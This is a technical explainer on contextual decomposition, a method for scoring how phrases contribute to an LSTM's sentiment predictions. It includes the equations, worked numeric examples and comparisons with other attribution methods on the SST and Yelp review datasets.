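# Contextual decomposition of LSTM predictions and hierarchical explanations of phrases

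## LSTMs, word scores and why phrases need their own scores

Contextual decomposition (CD) explains a single prediction of a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. An LSTM is a recurrent neural network that reads a sequence step by step and uses gates to control what its memory cell keeps, adds and outputs. For a chosen word or phrase in a sentence, CD splits the network's output score into a part that comes from the phrase and a part that involves the rest of the sentence. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) introduced CD in *Beyond Word Importance* to score phrases. They tested it on sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is favourable or unfavourable, so the examples in this literature are mostly excerpts from film and restaurant reviews. Trees of phrases built on such scores came a year later.

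### From words to logits

A neural network works on numbers, so the first step is to replace each word with a word embedding, a vector of numbers that training adjusts to suit the task. The film-review model of Murdoch and colleagues uses vectors of 300 numbers. A sentence of $T$ words then becomes a sequence of vectors $x_1, \dots, x_T$.

The LSTM goes through this sequence in order and carries two vectors along. The cell state $c_t$ is its running memory. The hidden state $h_t$ is the part of that memory which it passes to the next step and, at the end, to the classifier. Both start at zero, and six equations update them at each word:

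$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$
The sixth equation computes the new hidden state from the cell state that the fifth has just updated:

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The network learns the matrices $W$ and $V$ and the bias vectors $b$ in training. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so each entry of the output, forget and input gates ($o_t$, $f_t$ and $i_t$) sets the fraction of a value that passes through. The vector $g_t$ holds the candidate update, with entries between −1 and 1.

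Suppose one entry of the cell holds 2, and at the next word the forget gate is 0.5, the input gate 0.9 and the candidate −0.8. The new value is 0.5 × 2 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = 0.28. The forget gate has removed half of the old value, and the new word has cancelled most of the rest. If the output gate is 0.5, the corresponding entry of the hidden state is 0.5 × tanh(0.28), or about 0.14.

All three gates and the candidate are functions of both $h_{t-1}$ and $x_t$, so what "interesting" adds to the cell depends on whether "not" came before it.

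After the last word, a linear layer multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix $W$. The result $Wh_T$ contains one logit per class, the model's raw score for that class. The softmax turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(W_k h_T)}{\sum_m \exp(W_m h_T)}$$

Explanations like CD's work on the logits because contributions to a logit add up. If a phrase contributes 1 to the positive logit and nothing to the negative one, it multiplies the odds of "positive" by about 2.7, whatever the other words contribute.

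### Two collections of reviews

*Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews, broken down by a parser into 215,154 distinct phrases. Three people rated each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. They saw the phrases in random order so that the surrounding text would not sway them. Most short phrases were rated neutral, and strong sentiment tended to appear in longer ones. Many experiments drop the neutral sentences and keep two classes, which leaves 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for tuning and 1,821 for testing. With the phrase labels, researchers can compare the score a method assigns to part of a sentence with human judgement.

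The Yelp polarity data have no such labels, only one for each whole review. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built the dataset from a public release of customer reviews. It has 560,000 reviews for training and 38,000 for testing, and half are positive. One- and two-star reviews count as negative. Zhang and colleagues define the positive class as three and four stars, while Murdoch and colleagues define it as four and five. The reviews average 160 words, compared with a maximum of 52 in SST.

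### Crediting a prediction to single words

*Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) sorts interpretation methods by whether they trace a prediction to training examples or to parts of the current input. Attribution concerns the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines it as a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of input $x_i$ to the output $F(x)$, relative to a baseline $x'$ that represents an empty input. For text, the inputs are the entries of the word embeddings, and summing the contributions of a word's entries gives the word's score. An additive attribution also takes the score of a phrase to be the sum of its words' scores.

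**Gradient times input** is the simplest method. It multiplies each entry of a word's embedding by the gradient of the output with respect to that entry, then sums the products. For a linear model, this gives exactly coefficient times value. The method fails where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays level. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets a score of zero even though it alone raised the output from 0 to 1. The sigmoids and tanhs in an LSTM also level off, though never completely.

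**Integrated gradients** was their remedy. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so $x$ receives the correct score, 2 × 0.5 = 1. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. The method's weakness is the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding for text, but Murdoch and colleagues settled on a row of full stops only after long experiments, and even then about 6% of their Yelp samples gave unusable numbers.

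**Occlusion**, or leave one out, needs no calculus. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased one word at a time and recorded how much worse the model did on the correct label. Applied to a logit $F$, the score of a word or phrase $A$ is

$$\text{occ}(A) = F(x) - F(x \text{ without } A)$$

The method works on any model and needs one extra run per score. However, a sentence with a word erased may be unlike anything in the training data, so part of the change in output could be an artefact of the erasure. The scores still proved useful for finding errors. In a negative review containing the words "i should be enjoying this", Li and colleagues found that their LSTM gave the correct label a higher score when "enjoying" was erased, because the network had treated the word as positive.

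**Cell decomposition** is the direct ancestor of CD. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, started from the LSTM's own equations. Unrolling the update for $c_t$ writes the final cell state as a sum with one term per word:

$$c_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} e_j, \qquad e_j = \Big(\prod_{l=j+1}^{T} f_l\Big) \odot i_j \odot g_j$$

Each $e_j$ is what word $j$ wrote into the cell, shrunk by every forget gate that came later. To get from the cell to a logit, they added the terms in reading order and credited each word with the change it made:

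$$s_j = W_k\Big(o_T \odot \Big[\tanh\Big(\sum_{l \le j} e_l\Big) - \tanh\Big(\sum_{l < j} e_l\Big)\Big]\Big)$$

These scores sum exactly to the logit $W_k h_T$. Murdoch and Szlam showed that they carry information about the network by collecting high-scoring phrases and using them in a string-matching program to classify reviews. On Yelp, the program reached 86.5% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for the LSTM and 65.0% for phrases picked by gradients.

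They also have a flaw that no choice of phrases can fix. Both $i_j$ and $g_j$ depend on $h_{j-1}$, and therefore on all the earlier words. If "not" changes what the network adds to its cell state at "interesting", the formula attributes the whole change to "interesting".

### Orders of arrival and interactions

In cell decomposition, a word's credit depends on when it is added, because tanh is nonlinear and the same addition changes its output by different amounts depending on the sum so far. The Shapley value is a standard way in game theory to remove this dependence on order. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, according to Hart (2008) in *Shapley Value*. A player's Shapley value is the amount the player adds on joining a joint venture, averaged over all possible orders of arrival.

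In a game with two players, Ann alone earns 10, Bob alone earns 20, and together they earn 50. If Ann comes first, she adds 10 and Bob then adds 40. If Bob comes first, he adds 20 and Ann then adds 30. Ann's Shapley value is the average of 10 and 30, which is 20, and Bob's is the average of 40 and 20, which is 30. The two values add up to the 50 they earn together.

The pair earns 20 more than the two earn separately. An interaction score measures this surplus, or shortfall:

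$$I(A, B) = s(A \text{ and } B) - s(A) - s(B)$$

The interaction here is 50 − 10 − 20 = 20. With two players, the Shapley value gives each what they earn alone plus half of the interaction, so Ann's 20 is her own 10 plus 10 from the interaction. This split cannot be worked out from the final values alone.

There are other ways to divide the surplus. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Changing only one variable from its baseline leaves the output at 0, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the interaction between the two. The Shapley value assigns half to each variable, while integrated gradients assigns all of it to the smaller variable, $x_1$. They call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective" and say that integrated gradients, their method, does not address interactions between inputs.

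The Shapley value has a practical drawback too, since the number of orders explodes. Ten words can arrive in 3,628,800 ways.

### What goes wrong with "not interesting"

Another example, also with made-up numbers, uses the two-word sentence "not interesting" and a model whose negative logit is always zero, so the positive logit alone determines the prediction.

| Words present | Positive logit |
|---|---|
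| none | 0 |
| not | −0.5 |
| interesting | +2 |
| not interesting | −2 |

This model has learned negation, at least for this one word. "Interesting" is strong praise, and "not" turns it into criticism. The interaction score is −2 − (−0.5) − 2 = −3.5, larger than either word's own effect. Three ways of scoring the words give these results:

| Method | "not" | "interesting" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
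| Each word alone | −0.5 | +2 | +1.5 |
| Occlusion | −4 | −1.5 | −5.5 |
| Shapley value | −2.25 | +0.25 | −2 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the actual output. But a second model that simply adds −2.25 for "not" and +0.25 for "interesting" would also output −2 for this sentence and have the same Shapley values. In that model, "not" is just a negative word and does not negate "interesting". An additive attribution cannot distinguish the two models because it sets the phrase's score equal to the sum of its parts, which fixes the interaction at zero.

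The difference appears on other sentences. The second model would rate "not terrible" below "terrible", whereas human raters place it higher, though not necessarily on the positive side. For this reason, Socher and colleagues tested classifiers on negations of both positive and negative sentences. On 21 positive sentences and their negations, a classifier built on single words and word pairs reversed its prediction in 4 cases, and a network that combines meanings along the parse tree did so in 15. On negated negative sentences, the success rates were 27% and 82%. The first set is small, with each sentence worth almost five percentage points, but the gap between the classifiers is wide.

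In practice, word scores are enough to classify most reviews, because the vocabulary usually indicates the sentiment. In experiments by Murdoch and colleagues on the two-class version of SST, a logistic regression that ignores word order reached 83.2% accuracy, and their LSTM reached 87.2%. But whatever an LSTM gains from word order, it gains through interactions between words, and anyone explaining an LSTM presumably wants to see those interactions.

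Occlusion can give a phrase a score that is not the sum of its words' scores, because one can erase the whole phrase at once. But its scores for individual words can be misleading. In the table, "interesting" gets −1.5 because erasing it from "not interesting" leaves "not", which the model scores less negatively. This correctly measures the effect of deleting the word, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the model treats "interesting" as criticism. The interaction score is also affected. The whole phrase has an occlusion score of −2 − 0 = −2, and subtracting the word scores gives −2 − (−4) − (−1.5) = +3.5, the same size as before with the opposite sign. This reversal always happens for two words, because occlusion measures each word in the presence of the other. Interpreting an interaction score therefore requires knowing how the parts were scored.

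Real networks show the same pattern. Murdoch and colleagues looked at the phrase "used to be my favorite" in a Yelp review. "Favorite" has a strongly positive coefficient in a logistic regression, in the 93rd percentile, yet gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and cell decomposition all scored it as neutral or highly negative. They wanted a method that would score "favorite" as positive and the phrase around it as negative, both from a single prediction.

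## How contextual decomposition splits an LSTM's output

CD leaves the trained LSTM unchanged. Given one chosen word or run of words, the phrase in focus, it goes through the sentence once more and splits every number in the hidden state and the cell state into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

The phrase part, β, comes only from the phrase in focus. The context part, γ, contains every contribution that involves anything outside the phrase, including interactions between the phrase and the words around it. For example, if the phrase in focus is "favorite" in "used to be my favorite", the effect of "used to be" on "favorite" belongs to γ.

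Both parts start at zero. After the last word, the final layer splits the logits in the same way:

$$Wh_T = W\beta_T + W\gamma_T$$

The term $W\beta_T$ is the phrase's CD score. It has one entry per class, and Murdoch and colleagues interpret each entry like a logistic regression coefficient.

To carry the split from one word to the next, CD has to split the results of the LSTM's multiplications, sigmoids and tanhs. Products are easy to split because multiplication distributes over addition, so (2 + 3) × 4 is 2 × 4 plus 3 × 4. Sigmoids and tanhs are harder because they don't distribute in this way: tanh(2 − 1) is 0.76, while tanh(2) + tanh(−1) is 0.20. So CD first needs a way to divide the output of a sigmoid or tanh among its inputs.

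### Activation shares

Each gate adds up four inputs before it applies the sigmoid: the current word ($W x_t$), the phrase part of the previous hidden state ($V\beta_{t-1}$), its context part ($V\gamma_{t-1}$) and the bias ($b$). The candidate update does the same with a tanh. Call the inputs $y_1, \dots, y_N$. CD looks for numbers $L$ that satisfy

$$\tanh\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\Big) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{\tanh}(y_i)$$

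Each $L_{\tanh}(y_i)$ is an activation share, the portion of the output that CD credits to one input.

One way to find such numbers is to credit each input with the change it makes on arrival, as cell decomposition does with words:

$$L'_{\tanh}(y_k) = \tanh\Big(\sum_{j \le k} y_j\Big) - \tanh\Big(\sum_{j < k} y_j\Big)$$

This sum telescopes because every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Since tanh(0) is zero, only the final value remains. Unlike words, which come in reading order, the inputs to a gate have no natural order, because the word, the memory and the bias all arrive together.

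The order makes a large difference. If 2 comes before −1, the shares are 0.964 and −0.202. If −1 comes first, it gets −0.762 and 2 gets 1.523. CD therefore averages over all orders:

$$L_{\tanh}(y_k) = \frac{1}{N!} \sum_{\pi} \Big[\tanh\Big(y_k + \sum_{j \in P_\pi(k)} y_j\Big) - \tanh\Big(\sum_{j \in P_\pi(k)} y_j\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ runs over the possible orders and $P_\pi(k)$ is the set of inputs that come before $y_k$ in that order. With two inputs, the formula becomes

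$$L_{\tanh}(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

In the example, the input of 2 gets a share of (0.964 + 1.523) / 2 = 1.244, and the input of −1 gets −0.482. The shares add up to 0.762, which is tanh(2 − 1). The share of 1.244 is larger than any value tanh can output, but this is harmless because only the sum of the shares has to equal the tanh output.

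This is the calculation used to divide Ann and Bob's earnings, with the inputs as players and the tanh of their sum as the earnings. Murdoch and colleagues describe it as an approximation to Shapley values. Averaging over all orders gives the exact Shapley value within one tanh, but the overall result is approximate because CD does this inside each gate separately instead of across the words of the whole sentence. Working gate by gate also keeps the computation small, since four inputs can arrive in only 24 orders.

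Murdoch and colleagues call this step "linearizing". Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, avoid the word because the functions $L$ are still nonlinear. $L_{\tanh}(y_1)$ also depends on all the other inputs, although the notation shows only $y_1$. Without the −1 beside it, the input of 2 would get 0.964 instead of 1.244.

### Putting the bias first

Sigmoids raise a problem that tanhs do not have. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the telescoping differences add up to

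$$\sigma\Big(\sum_i y_i\Big) - \sigma(0) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i y_i\Big) - 0.5$$

When an LSTM gate's input is zero, its sigmoid outputs 0.5, and this value does not come from any input. The decomposition still has to assign it to some share, or the shares will not add up to the gate's value.

Murdoch and colleagues write only that the sigmoid shares follow "analogously". They also say that they saw improvements when they restricted the average to orders in which the bias comes first, though they give no figures. The restriction settles the matter of the missing half. Murdoch's own program shows how, in the adapted copy that is part of INK Lab's *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models* (2020), a public code repository. Write $a$ for the phrase's input to the gate and $d$ for the context's. The program computes

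$$L_\sigma(b) = \sigma(b)$$
$$L_\sigma(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(a + b) - \sigma(b)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(a + d + b) - \sigma(d + b)\big]$$
$$L_\sigma(d) = \sigma(a + d + b) - L_\sigma(a) - L_\sigma(b)$$

The bias gets σ(b), the gate's value when the bias is its only input. This consists of the bias's own effect, σ(b) − 0.5, plus the 0.5 that was left over. The phrase and the context then split the rest by the two-input average, starting from σ(b) instead of zero.

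Jumelet and colleagues object to this ordering. A bias that always comes first gets the same share however large the other inputs are, and they argue that this share is too large. The sigmoid is steepest around zero, so an input that starts from zero usually gains more than one added after the sigmoid has begun to level off. For example, if a bias of 1 comes before a single other input of 2, the bias gets 0.231 on top of the leftover 0.5 (the sigmoid's value at zero), and the other input gets only 0.222, although it is twice as large. Averaging over both orders gives the bias 0.151 and the other input 0.301.

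Jumelet and colleagues first studied how language models handle grammatical number and gender with the bias placed first in the ordering, then reran the study with all orderings. The exact numbers changed, but the conclusions stayed the same. This supports their conclusions, but it does not show which ordering is better for sentiment. The only evidence on that is the improvement Murdoch and colleagues mention.

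The program also departs from the published equations in a smaller way. The equations treat the current word and the phrase part of the memory as separate inputs, while the program adds them before computing any shares, as Jumelet and colleagues do. This can change the result. For example, if a gate receives +1 from the current word, +1 from the phrase's earlier words, −2 from the context and a bias of zero, splitting first and then adding gives the phrase 0.408 of the gate, while adding first gives it 0.381. The gap is small here, but an implementation of CD based on the equations should not be expected to match the program's output exactly.

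### Multiplying out the cell update

The shares turn every gate into a sum, which makes it possible to multiply out the cell update $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$. To keep the formulas short, write $f^x$, $f^\beta$, $f^\gamma$ and $f^b$ for the shares of the forget gate that belong to the current word, the phrase part of the memory, the context part and the bias, and do the same for $i$ and $g$. The update becomes

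$$f_t \odot c_{t-1} = (f^x + f^\beta + f^\gamma + f^b) \odot (\beta^c_{t-1} + \gamma^c_{t-1})$$
$$i_t \odot g_t = (i^x + i^\beta + i^\gamma + i^b) \odot (g^x + g^\beta + g^\gamma + g^b)$$

The top line expands into 8 products and the bottom line into 16. Each product is a cross-term with a simple interpretation. For example, $i^\gamma \odot g^x$ is the part of the current word's update that earlier context let through or blocked.

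CD assigns every cross-term to the phrase part, β, or the context part, γ. A term goes to β if all its factors come from the phrase, or if one factor comes from the phrase and the other is a bias share. Any term with a context factor goes to γ. The product of two bias shares also goes to γ, because neither factor comes from the phrase.

While the current word belongs to the phrase, the rule gives these equations for the old memory:

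$$\beta^f_t = (f^x + f^\beta + f^b) \odot \beta^c_{t-1}$$
$$\gamma^f_t = f^\gamma \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + f_t \odot \gamma^c_{t-1}$$

For the new material they are

$$\beta^u_t = (i^x + i^\beta) \odot (g^x + g^\beta + g^b) + i^b \odot (g^x + g^\beta)$$
$$\gamma^u_t = i^\gamma \odot g_t + i_t \odot g^\gamma - i^\gamma \odot g^\gamma + i^b \odot g^b$$

The last line subtracts $i^\gamma \odot g^\gamma$ because it occurs in both of the products before it and should count only once. Adding the pieces gives the new cell state, $\beta^c_t = \beta^f_t + \beta^u_t$ and $\gamma^c_t = \gamma^f_t + \gamma^u_t$.

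The table below shows the pattern. As in the program, the current word and the phrase's earlier words form a single phrase share, which reduces the number of cross-terms to 15. The two columns for the old cell use shares of the forget gate, and the three columns for the candidate use shares of the input gate.

| Gate share | Old cell, phrase part | Old cell, context part | Candidate, phrase share | Candidate, context share | Candidate, bias share |
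|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase | β | γ | β | γ | β |
| Context | γ | γ | γ | γ | γ |
| Bias | β | γ | β | γ | γ |

Five terms go to the phrase and ten to the context, the same count that Jumelet and colleagues give.

Attributing the product of a phrase term and a bias term to the phrase makes sense if the biases are treated as part of the model. A gate with a large positive bias is open by default, so a word that passes through it needs no help from other words and gets the credit. Without these products, most words would score close to zero, because much of a typical gate's opening comes from the bias and from the sigmoid's value of one half at zero input.

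### Words inside and outside the phrase

The equations above hold while the LSTM reads the phrase. Before and after it, the current word is context, so its shares join those of $\gamma$:

$$\beta^f_t = (f^\beta + f^b) \odot \beta^c_{t-1}$$
$$\beta^u_t = i^\beta \odot (g^\beta + g^b) + i^b \odot g^\beta$$

The context part takes what remains of each product, $f_t \odot c_{t-1} - \beta^f_t$ and $i_t \odot g_t - \beta^u_t$.

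The appendix of Murdoch and colleagues' paper combines both cases in one general formula, but with misprinted conditions. As printed, the word's share of the forget gate goes to the context when $t > q$ and $t < r$, where $q$ and $r$ are the positions of the phrase's first and last words. That describes steps inside the phrase, but the condition should be $t < q$ or $t > r$. Murdoch's 2019 doctoral dissertation, *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing*, repeats the misprint and adds another in the two-input formula for tanh. The equations in the paper's main text are correct.

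In the recursion, β stays at zero until the phrase's first word, because a zero input always gets a zero share. During the phrase, β receives each word's own contribution and the cross-terms between the phrase's words. After the phrase ends, no new word can add to β directly. The phrase part remains in the memory and can still add to β through the gates and the candidate, but only in terms that involve it alone or with the biases.

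What happens when a later word makes the LSTM forget the phrase is less obvious. Suppose one entry of the cell holds 2, all of it from the phrase. The next word nearly closes the forget gate: the bias share is 0.7, the context share is −0.6 and the phrase share is zero, so the gate stands at 0.1. The LSTM keeps 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. CD splits this as

$$\beta^f = 0.7 \times 2 = 1.4, \qquad \gamma^f = -0.6 \times 2 = -1.2$$

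The two parts add up to 0.2, as required, but the phrase part is seven times the value left in the cell. CD attributes the forgetting to the later word, so it counts it in the context part.

This is the right treatment for finding what a phrase contributes by itself, because it lets a phrase near the start of a review keep a strongly positive score even if the second half overrides it. But 1.4 is the wrong number for measuring how much of the phrase reached the output. Jumelet and colleagues wanted something closer to that second measure, and they counted such terms differently.

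Under this rule, the words in focus need not be adjacent. Murdoch and colleagues define a phrase as an unbroken run of words, but the program accepts a list of separate stretches and checks at each step whether the current word falls into one of them. In "not particularly good", for example, one could put "not" and "good" in focus and leave "particularly" in the context.

### From the cell state to the class score

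The cell state now has two parts. To get the hidden state, the two-input formula divides the tanh between them, and the output gate multiplies both:

$$\beta_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\beta^c_t), \qquad \gamma_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\gamma^c_t)$$

In the forgetting example, with no new material, the tanh shares are 0.958 for the phrase and −0.761 for the context. An output gate of 0.5 halves them to 0.479 and −0.380, which sum to a hidden state entry of 0.099. Decompositions like this often produce large parts of opposite sign, so a phrase can have a high CD score even when the logit is near zero.

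Murdoch and colleagues do not divide the output gate $o_t$. They report that dividing it, as they did the forget gate, brought no improvement. Jumelet and colleagues do divide it in their version. When the gate is undivided, the context can enlarge or shrink the phrase part, because $o_t$ depends on all the words read so far.

These hidden parts feed into the gates at the next word, and this repeats until the end of the sentence, where the final layer gives $W\beta_T$. With two classes, this contains a "positive" score and a "negative" score for the phrase. To colour words in a figure, Murdoch and colleagues use the difference between the two scores, which in their models was about twice the size of either one.

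Many classifiers add a bias to the logits in the final layer. This bias does not come from any word, and Jumelet and colleagues and INK Lab both keep it separate. The logit is then the sum of the phrase's score, the context's score and the bias.

Even when the phrase in focus is the whole sentence, its CD score does not equal the logit. At every word, the rule for bias times bias assigns the term $i^b \odot g^b$ to the context part, which the score excludes. INK Lab's copy of the program removes this discrepancy by assigning the term to the phrase on steps inside it, so the context part of a whole sentence is zero. Jumelet and colleagues credit this addition to Singh and colleagues in 2019.

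### "Not good" in a one-unit cell

An invented example with a single memory cell shows how these rules produce an interaction. The LSTM has read "not" and is now reading "good". The input gate receives +1 from "good", −2 from "not" through the previous hidden state, and zero from the bias. The candidate update receives only +1, from "good". To keep the arithmetic short, the example treats the product $i \odot g$ at this word as the output and leaves out whatever the LSTM stored in the cell when it read "not".

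The LSTM computes

$$i = \sigma(1 - 2) = 0.269, \qquad g = \tanh(1) = 0.762, \qquad i \cdot g = 0.205$$

Without "not", the gate would be σ(1) = 0.731 and the product 0.557. In this network, "not" cuts the update to a little over a third of that product by lowering the gate value for "good", rather than by adding anything negative to the cell.

Next come the activation shares. The bias goes first and gets σ(0) = 0.5. "Good" and "not" split the rest:

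$$L_\sigma(\text{good}) = \tfrac{1}{2}[\sigma(1) - \sigma(0)] + \tfrac{1}{2}[\sigma(-1) - \sigma(-2)] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.231) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.150) = 0.190$$
$$L_\sigma(\text{not}) = \tfrac{1}{2}[\sigma(-2) - \sigma(0)] + \tfrac{1}{2}[\sigma(-1) - \sigma(1)] = \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.381) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.462) = -0.421$$

As a check, 0.190 − 0.421 + 0.5 = 0.269. The candidate needs no splitting, because all of its 0.762 comes from "good". Three cross-terms are left, and where each one goes depends on the phrase in focus:

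| Cross-term (gate share × candidate share) | Value | Focus on "good" | Focus on "not" | Focus on "not good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" × "good" | 0.145 | β | γ | β |
| "not" × "good" | −0.321 | γ | γ | β |
| bias × "good" | 0.381 | β | γ | β |
| **Phrase part** | | **0.526** | **0** | **0.205** |

The interaction score is 0.205 − 0.526 − 0 = −0.321, which equals the cross-term between "not" and "good". That term counts toward the context part when only one of the words is in focus and toward the phrase part when both are. The same mechanism applies in a full LSTM, but the interaction score is no longer a single product, because there are many such terms spread over many steps and the shares can shift when the phrase changes.

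Cell decomposition would assign the whole 0.205 to "good" and not show the negation. CD gives "good" 0.526, close to the 0.557 it would have had by itself, and puts the negative contribution from "not" in a separate term. The two scores for "good" differ slightly because half of the average for "good" is computed with "not" already present, so a little of the context remains in the phrase part.

If the leftover half were credited to no word, "good" would score only 0.145 and the phrase "not good" would get 0.145 − 0.321 = −0.176, although the LSTM's actual product is positive. Bias-first ordering avoids this by treating the half-open gate as the default state and crediting its contribution to "good".

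A small change to the example brings in the other kinds of cross-term. Give the candidate a bias of 0.3 and keep everything else. The candidate is now tanh(1.3) = 0.862, of which the bias gets tanh(0.3) = 0.291 and "good" gets 0.570. The LSTM's product rises to 0.232, and the phrase parts become:

| Phrase in focus | Phrase part | Context part |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.449 | −0.218 |
| "not" | −0.123 | 0.355 |
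| "not good" | 0.086 | 0.146 |

"Not" now has a negative score of its own, because it also closes the gate on the candidate's bias, and the product of a phrase share and a bias share counts toward the phrase. The interaction score is 0.086 − 0.449 + 0.123 = −0.240. "Not good" has a context part of 0.146, the bias-times-bias term (0.5 × 0.291), even though the sentence has no other words. Assigning that term to the phrase instead would raise the score of "not good" from 0.086 to 0.232 without changing the network or the sentence.

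### What the exact sum guarantees

At every step, β and γ add up to the LSTM's hidden state, apart from rounding error, because the activation shares add up to the gate and multiplying out a product keeps every term. INK Lab's copy of the program includes a suggested check in a comment, which is that the two scores should add up to the LSTM's output minus the final-layer bias.

The check catches programming errors but not a bad division, because moving a cross-term from one part to the other doesn't change the sum. An implementation that assigned all 15 terms to γ would give every phrase a score of zero and still pass. Different ways of ordering the inputs or handling the output gate also change the scores, but any that preserve the totals will pass.

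CD can therefore fairly be described as exact or approximate, depending on whether the description concerns the total or the meaning of a part. Murdoch and colleagues compare it with earlier methods that compute "an exact decomposition". *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), which uses CD to measure how strongly words depend on each other, calls CD an approximation that cannot exactly compute a word's impact on the predicted label. It names the allocation of credit between a phrase and its interactions as a source of error.

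In a nonlinear network, it is unclear what a word's exact impact would be. For "good" in the original example, one could defend 0.557 (its effect without "not"), 0.205 (its effect with "not") or CD's 0.526. We cannot tell from the equations alone which value is most useful to someone reading an explanation.

### The cost of a score

CD needs no training and no gradients. It computes each score in one pass through the sentence, carrying two hidden states instead of one and evaluating each sigmoid or tanh in the gates at four points instead of one. This makes a pass somewhat slower than an ordinary run of the LSTM, by a factor that does not grow with sentence length.

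CD keeps only two parts, so it needs a separate pass for every phrase, and the computation adds up. The documentation of diagnnose, the software library that includes Jumelet and Hupkes's version of CD, describes an alternative that follows all the words at once, each with its own part. Without approximations, the computation for this alternative grows exponentially with the number of words and soon becomes infeasible beyond ten. CD avoids that growth by keeping only two parts.

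A sentence of $T$ words contains $T(T+1)/2$ unbroken phrases, counting single words and the whole sentence. Scoring every phrase takes 1,378 passes for the longest review in SST, which has 52 words, and 12,880 for a Yelp review of average length. Murdoch and colleagues cite computational reasons for limiting their Yelp results to a random subset of sentences with at most 40 words, which have at most 820 phrases each. An interaction score between two neighbouring phrases takes only three passes.

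## Tests of contextual decomposition on sentiment and on tasks with known answers

CD's equations make the two parts of a logit add up to the whole however CD divides it, so experiments are needed to show that the division is a good one. Murdoch and colleagues tested CD on two LSTMs that classify reviews as positive or negative. The SST model has a hidden state of 168 numbers and reaches 87.2% accuracy. The Yelp model has an error rate of 4.6%, compared with 5.7% for a logistic regression on short runs of words.

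They compared CD with gradient times input, integrated gradients, leave one out and cell decomposition. For every method except CD and leave one out, they scored a phrase by summing the scores of its words.

### Agreement with a simpler model

The first experiment concerns single words. A logistic regression that ignores word order has one coefficient per word, and researchers generally trust these coefficients as explanations because the model only adds them up. For each word in the validation set, Murdoch and colleagues compared the coefficient with the score that each method extracted from the LSTM. The first two columns of the table give the correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The last column is from a later experiment on phrases.

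| Method | Word scores, SST | Word scores, Yelp | Separation of opposing phrases, SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| Leave one out | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |

CD comes first on SST by a small margin and second on Yelp, behind cell decomposition. The paper gives no error bars, so it is hard to say whether a gap of 0.03 or 0.04 is more than noise.

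A higher correlation is also not always better. The LSTM beats the regression by four percentage points on SST, presumably because it uses word order, so a perfect account of the LSTM would not match the regression exactly. The test can identify a method whose scores are mostly noise, but it is a poor way to choose between two decent methods.

Scaling may also have lowered the gradient method's correlation. Murdoch and colleagues took the gradient of the output probability, not the logit. With two classes, the slope of the probability with respect to the logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 when the model is 60% sure and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. The same word can therefore score about 24 times lower in a clear-cut review. This lowers the correlation across reviews even if the method ranks the words within each review correctly. Murdoch and colleagues rescaled the integrated gradients scores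 for each review, but they mention no such step for the other methods.

### Phrases that oppose their surroundings

In the review containing "used to be my favorite", CD scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, as its inventors wanted. To find out whether this was typical, they searched the Yelp data for phrases of up to five words that had a strong score in the regression (above 1.5 in absolute value) and contained a shorter phrase with a strong score in the opposite direction. They plotted each method's scores for the positive and negative subphrases. The two distributions nearly coincided for the four older methods and were clearly separate for CD. The paper doesn't quantify this gap.

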